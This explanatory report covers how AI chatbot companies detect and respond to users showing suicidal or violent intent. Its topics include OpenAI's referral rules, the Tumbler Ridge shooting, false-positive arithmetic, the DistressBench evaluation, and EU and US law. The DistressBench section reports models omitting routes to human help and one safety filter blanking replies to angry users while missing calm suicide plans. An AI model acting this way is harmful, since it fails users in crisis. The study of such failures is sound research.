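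| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply with a crisis line | The user seems distressed or suicidal | Only the user |
| Ending the chat | The user seems fixated on violence | Only the user |
| Ban | The user breaks the rules, for example by planning violence | Only the user, in most cases |
| Notice to parents | A teenager with a linked account shows possible acute distress | The parents |
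| Notice to a trusted contact | An adult may need more support | Someone the user has chosen |
| Referral to police | There is an imminent and credible risk to other people | The police |

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would add the trusted-contact option. The company's power to end chats is newer, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that it may also pause an account after several such chats. Users can appeal bans.

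OpenAI treats suicide and violence differently. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Its April 2026 post again describes police referral only for harm to others. This seems sensible because many people hide suicidal thoughts for fear of what will happen if they disclose them. But it may also mean that nobody checks on an adult who ignores the suggested crisis line and has no trusted contact.

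### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap between the groups.

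The company also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This category is broader than the one behind the 0.15% figure because it includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. OpenAI warned that all these numbers could change materially as its methods improved. Neither the April 2026 post nor the May 2026 post about its safeguards gave new estimates.

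Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million users and correctly leaves 99% of all other users unflagged. Both accuracy figures are illustrative, because OpenAI's posts don't give the sensitivity or specificity of its system. By the formula for positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (0.9 × 0.0015) / (0.9 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) = 0.12

Only about 12% of the flags would be right. Each week, the detector would flag 1.08 million users correctly and about 8 million wrongly, and miss another 120,000. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 19,000 people working full time. It could flag fewer users by raising the threshold, but would then miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives.

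### False alarms in the estimate itself

The 0.15% may include many false alarms, because the company had to detect these conversations to count them. The detector in the example would flag 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true share. Anyone who mistook the 1.13% for the prevalence would conclude that 9 million users were planning or intending suicide.

If researchers know a detector's sensitivity, s, and false positive rate, q, they can correct for this:

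true prevalence = (share flagged − q) / (s − q)

Suppose the 0.15% was the share of users flagged by a much better detector, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The true prevalence would then be (0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.056%, and a third of the flagged users would be true cases. With a specificity of 99.85%, the detector would flag 0.15% of users even if none were suicidal.

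OpenAI may have avoided this error by having people check a sample of the flagged conversations, but it doesn't explain in its post how it turned flags into estimates. The true figure could also be higher than 0.15%. A detector that misses half the relevant conversations and raises no false alarms would give an estimate of half the true prevalence, and no detector can count people who never mention their plans. The estimate is good evidence that such conversations are uncommon but numerous, though it is poor evidence of whether the weekly number is closer to 400,000 or 2 million.

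The post also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This agreement rate doesn't measure how accurately anyone identified the users at risk.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, and passed it to human reviewers. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes conversations over several days about scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it.

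OpenAI banned the account instead. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explains in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

In February 2026, about eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, including children at a school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured and that the attacker then died by suicide. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

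After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for recognising returning banned users had missed. The company gave this account to the police as well.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes a looser referral rule. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to find an imminent risk. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. According to the letter, OpenAI worked with outside experts on these criteria "several months ago", so it seems to have begun changing the rule before the killings. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April, the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

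### What one missed case can show

In this case, the process failed at referral, where the rule required evidence of a plan that the conversations apparently did not contain. The software had already flagged the account and people had read the conversations, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision. The ban also did little to protect anyone, because OpenAI could no longer monitor that account and the user was able to use another.

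The Tumbler Ridge case alone can't show where the threshold for referring accounts to the police should be, because that depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the police can prevent one in ten of the attacks they are warned about. If staff see ten equally alarming accounts for every account followed by an attack, the company would have to make about 100 referrals to prevent one attack. If they see 1,000, it would have to make about 10,000.

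As with any weak flag, the value of 10,000 referrals depends on whether they lead to polite conversations or to armed raids and weeks in custody. Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented this attack, because the police would have been responding, eight months before it, to conversations with no apparent imminent plan.

Hindsight also affects how people read the evidence. OpenAI's staff judged the account in June 2025 without knowing what would happen. The statement that the company would now refer the same account comes from people who know the outcome, and reviewers might not recognise a similar account among thousands. Because the news covers attacks that follow a missed warning but not harmless users whom reviewers rightly left alone, public pressure after such an attack will tend to lower the threshold for referral, whether or not it was too high.

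People with experience of these decisions disagree about what should change. In the article The Star reprinted, Marple argues that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible, and that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might make its product look bad. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports could overwhelm the police unless they were timely and specific. OpenAI said it worried about the distress an interrogation causes when a report turns out to be unfounded. Marple's argument is a good reason for outsiders to review the company's decisions, but if every doubtful case went to the police, they would have to deal with the false alarms instead.

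### Referrals and their outcomes

OpenAI has published one count of its referrals to law enforcement, which was more than 200 between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). With 800 million users, that is about one referral for every 4 million people. The company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The count therefore can't show whether the looser rule led to more referrals or whether the referrals were correct.

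OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

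His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked some of the context they would need to tell a plan from a story or an angry outburst. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to the jailing of a man who never meant to act on what he wrote. His arrest isn't evidence for either possibility, because police based it on the same conversations whose meaning is disputed.

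Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because an attack that the police prevent can look like a false alarm. Investigators can partly solve this by looking for independent evidence, such as a weapon, a map or messages to friends. A useful report would give both the share of referrals in which the police found such evidence and the number of attacks by users the company had not referred.

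OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats it ends automatically.

### DistressBench: recognising a crisis and responding to it

Most published tests of chatbots with users in crisis measure the chatbots' replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for instance, reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about self-harm intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3% after an update. A reply passed if it contained nothing OpenAI's rules forbid, so a model that overlooked the danger could still pass.

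*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test from researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, covering users who were contemplating harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of what a good reply should do, such as recognising the danger, calming the situation and directing the user to the right crisis service. Three language models judged whether chatbots' replies met these criteria. Their combined verdicts agreed with clinicians' labels at a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians.

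The best of the 25 models met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The table shows the median results for five of the seven kinds of criteria.

| What the reply should do | Criteria met by the median model |
|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% |
| Give suitable sources of help | 70.3% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% |

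Models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 of the conversations that Rein and colleagues scored. In 35.3% of these, the models missed at least one action that the clinician had specified for connecting the user with help. A model could fail this way and still offer some help, for example by suggesting a general crisis line when the clinician had asked for a more specific service.

The researchers examined 200 of the failures. In 18% of them, the final reply lacked any route to human help, and in 5.5% the whole conversation did. If the sample is typical, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. That is far below the 35.3% failure rate, but still a serious problem for a service that may have a million such conversations a week.

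The failures don't seem to come mainly from inability. When Rein and colleagues showed models a missed criterion and two replies, the models could usually pick the reply that met it, but without the criterion they usually preferred the other reply. When the missing action was offering sources of help, the models' explanations described the omission as right in 39.4% of cases. It may sometimes be right, since a list of phone numbers can seem cold to someone who wants to talk. The experiment can't show whether the models or the clinicians had the better judgement.

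Replies were little better in more urgent conversations, with average scores of 70.0% when users were planning harm and 71.9% when they were already acting on it. One model's safety filter was triggered by an angry tone but mostly missed calmly described plans. It returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

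The conversations are invented, in English, and based on American crisis services. Longer replies tended to score higher, partly because they have room to meet more criteria. Rein and colleagues do not claim that high-scoring replies prevent harm to real users, and they found only weak evidence that scores match clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the company Mpathic's tests of AI models, including 300 role plays about suicide that 50 clinicians designed. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where users may present dangerous behaviour as dieting, fitness or self-discipline.

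### Stated distress and future acts

Clinicians can read a conversation to check whether someone has written about wanting to die, but even a perfect reading of the text may not be enough to predict whether that person will attempt suicide.

About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide each year. If the same is true of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 1,500 of them die by suicide in an average week. OpenAI's estimate implies that 1.2 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Even if everyone who died had shown such signs that week, only about one in 800 of the users who showed them would have died. Many more will attempt suicide and survive, and some will die later, so the danger to these users is greater than that figure suggests. But even a system that correctly recognised every explicit statement would be a very weak predictor of death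 within the week, and it would miss people who tell the chatbot nothing.

Anyone who writes about wanting to die deserves a supportive reply, whether or not they would attempt suicide, but deciding whether to send the police requires predicting what they will do. To test how well chatbot conversations can inform that decision, researchers would have to follow both flagged and unflagged users and record what happened to them, as studies of health records do using death registries. A chatbot company could do this only by linking private conversations to real names and official records, which many users would see as a further invasion of their privacy.

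## Laws that forbid such inference and laws that require it

The European Union bans some software that infers people's emotions, while California and New York require companies to look for suicidal thoughts in what users tell certain chatbots. These laws cover different data, settings and uses, but none sets a minimum accuracy for the inferences.

### The EU ban on emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't specify what data the systems use, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The law firm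 Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions in their current form.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply this definition to the ban. The Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that infer emotion from keystrokes, voice or facial expressions, but not from the content of written text. An employer's software could therefore infer stress from the words "Fine. You'll have it tonight" without breaking the ban, but not from the rhythm of the employee's typing.

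A court could still decide that the ban covers text, because Article 5 itself isn't limited to biometric data and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission's main argument for excluding text is consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which do depend on a definition limited to biometric data.

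The ban protects job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its workers'. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, so a biometric system for detecting burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. An employer may measure stress only where stress creates a specific danger, for example when someone operates dangerous machinery, and may not reuse the data to judge performance. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so software that warns a tired pilot is legal.

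Legislators justified the ban partly on the grounds that emotion recognition has limited reliability and does not generalise across cultures and situations. Those objections apply to text too, because models' readings often agree only weakly with writers' own reports. But the ban sets no accuracy standard, so a biometric system that read employees' emotions perfectly would still be illegal.

### Predicting crimes from a profile

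Article 5 also bans AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. One of the Commission's examples is a police system that predicts terrorism from a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

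The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a suspect's messages about buying weapons. The Commission warns that any additional evidence must be substantial, so an agency can't escape the ban by adding one token fact to a profile.

Companies that profile customers for ordinary business or safety reasons are generally outside the ban, unless the law gives them a policing task. A chatbot company that looks for violent plans is probably also outside it because it relies on what users write about an attack. A system that scored users' personalities for dangerousness on behalf of the police would be much harder to defend.

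This ban doesn't depend on accuracy either, but the Commission cites a related ruling on false alarms, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice considered software that screens air passengers for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required a person to review every match individually, to identify false positives and prevent discrimination. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged turned out on review to be false matches.

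### High-risk systems from December 2027

The Act allows other risky systems but regulates them. Its high-risk list includes biometric emotion recognition where it is legal, lie detectors used by the police, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The entry on workers isn't limited to biometric data. So software that reads employees' messages for signs of stress could be high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate staff, even though the ban doesn't cover it.

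The duties for these systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by these dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Act's transparency duties were not postponed, according to the law firm COBALT, so companies that use biometric emotion recognition on customers have had to tell them since August 2026.

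The Act will require high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it gives no figure. Developers must declare the accuracy they measured, the metrics they used, and foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. This could help buyers a great deal if developers treat a lower base rate in use as such a circumstance. But a developer might declare only a system's accuracy on a test where half the cases were positive, and a buyer could easily mistake that figure for the share of flags that will be right.

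### Inferred health data and automated decisions

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that a system the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers all personal data, including text and what a company infers from it.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, including mental health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Its list of sensitive data does not include emotions, so a note that a user seems annoyed is ordinary personal data, but a note that the user seems depressed concerns health. A note that the user seems stressed could be either, depending on whether it describes a busy week or suggests an illness.

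Article 9 covers sensitive information that is inferred as well as information that is stated. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that it applied to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company that infers depression from someone's posts therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its inferences are unreliable.

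The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are not. How this applies to a probability is less clear. If the user was calm, the stored sentence "User is stressed about work" is false, but "60% probability of stress, inferred from one message" could still be a fair record, provided the system is well calibrated. The preamble to the GDPR calls for appropriate statistical procedures and a low risk of error in profiling, but sets no threshold.

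Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data. Dismissing an employee would be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but suggesting a crisis line probably would not.

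A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if a software company supplied scores predicting which employees will resign and a manager almost always followed them. Neither the article nor the ruling sets a minimum accuracy for such scores.

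### Companion chatbot laws

American states have moved towards requiring detection. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 state bills on chatbots in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Two laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), set out specific duties concerning suicide.

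| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What to detect | Users' expressions of suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| What to do for the user | Refer them to a crisis service and prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm | Refer them to a crisis service |
| What to publish or report | The protocol, and from July 2027 a yearly report to the state | Nothing under this provision |
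| Standard of detection | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Required accuracy | None stated | None stated |
| Enforcement | Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day |

*New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, by the law firm Manatt, is the source for the New York penalties. It adds that individuals can't currently sue under the law.

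California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general chatbot like ChatGPT may well qualify, since the definition depends on what a system can do. The Virginia report argues that lawmakers shouldn't separate "companions" from other chatbots, because people use both for emotional support and the technology creates the same risks in both.

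Neither law requires a company to contact the police, a relative or anyone else about a suicidal user, or to detect threats to other people. A New York bill from March 2025 would have covered physical and financial harm to others (BillTrack50, 2025), but the provision now in force covers only suicide and self-harm.

California's law doesn't say what evidence makes a method "evidence-based", though the term sounds stricter than "reasonable efforts". A questionnaire validated in clinics may qualify, but that validation doesn't show that a classifier can detect suicidal thoughts in chat. The yearly reports must include the number of crisis referrals, but not how many users the system missed or wrongly flagged, so they won't show how well detection works. A rise from 10,000 referrals to 20,000 could mean better detection, more false alarms or more users.

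Both laws penalise companies for failing to refer people in distress, but not for making unnecessary referrals. This encourages companies to set a low threshold for referral. That is probably the right incentive when the referral is a message with a phone number, since an unneeded one does little harm.

Detecting suicidal thoughts reduces users' privacy even when the response is mild. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may need to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about mental health, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. A company that offers the same chatbot in California and the EU has to detect suicidal thoughts under California law and find an exception in EU law that allows it to process health data.

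### From therapists to chatbot companies

A legal duty to warn would go further than a referral, because the company would have to tell someone other than the user. The usual precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which Lior recounts in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

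In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most US states now recognise some version of this duty. The court considered the objection that therapists can't predict violence reliably, but imposed the duty anyway. It judged therapists by the ordinary skill of their profession, not by how often their predictions were correct. No established profession sets such a standard for people who review chatbot conversations.

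The law currently lets companies choose whether to disclose a user's messages in an emergency. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that US law permits disclosure if a company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Canadian law also permits disclosure in emergencies. Neither country requires disclosure, so OpenAI broke no law when it did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. When Canadian officials met OpenAI after the attack, the company described a looser referral rule, which was its own policy.

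EU law is already stricter for some services. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The article sets no accuracy standard beyond suspicion, and it is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

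Lior and Van Dort both proposed new duties in 2026. Lior favours a narrow duty that would apply only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. Van Dort would have companies send serious threats to a central tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. Van Dort's proposal is based on the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, under which large companies can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report material they know about but don't have to search for it. Neither proposal specifies what share of reports should turn out to be justified.

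### Arguments over a duty to warn

The main argument for a duty is that a company shouldn't be free to ignore a serious danger it knows about when it can easily alert someone. Chatbot companies often know of such dangers because they already scan conversations. In a lawsuit that Lior describes, a father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks but did not restrict it before the son died by suicide. Lior also argues that a duty would be easier to justify for these companies than for therapists, who are bound by strict confidentiality.

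But users may expect just as much privacy despite the weaker legal protection. Many people already hide suicidal thoughts from therapists out of fear, and some tell an app what they won't tell an interviewer. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that a duty to warn would deter patients from seeking treatment and speaking openly. Some evidence supports this concern. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. States differ in many other ways, so the estimate is uncertain, and chatbot users may react differently from patients.

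Limiting the duty to threats against others, as OpenAI limits its police referrals, would protect some of this openness. But suicidal and violent thoughts can occur together, and a sentence like "By Friday they'll all be sorry" could express either. Users may also not know what the company reports.

False alarms are the other main objection, since almost none of the people who write about violence will commit it. Van Dort acknowledges that a police visit to someone who has broken no law can escalate and cause serious harm. Expert review should help, because experts can dismiss obvious fiction and anger without a plan. But they would see much the same text as the company's own staff, and would often need evidence from outside the conversation to tell whether a threat was real. If the law punished companies only for reporting too little, companies would have good reason to report every doubtful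 case, and the experts could receive far more reports than they could assess.

Lior warns that a duty could instead lead companies to monitor less, so that they don't acquire knowledge that makes them liable. A tipline law without a duty to search would allow this. Lawmakers could prevent it by also requiring companies to detect threats, as New York does for suicidal thoughts, but companies would then have to scan everyone's private conversations for signs of violence.

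A duty to report only credible and imminent threats would reduce false reports, but it might not have applied to the case that prompted these proposals, because OpenAI saw no such threat in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. Van Dort concedes that mandatory reporting may not resolve cases like this one.
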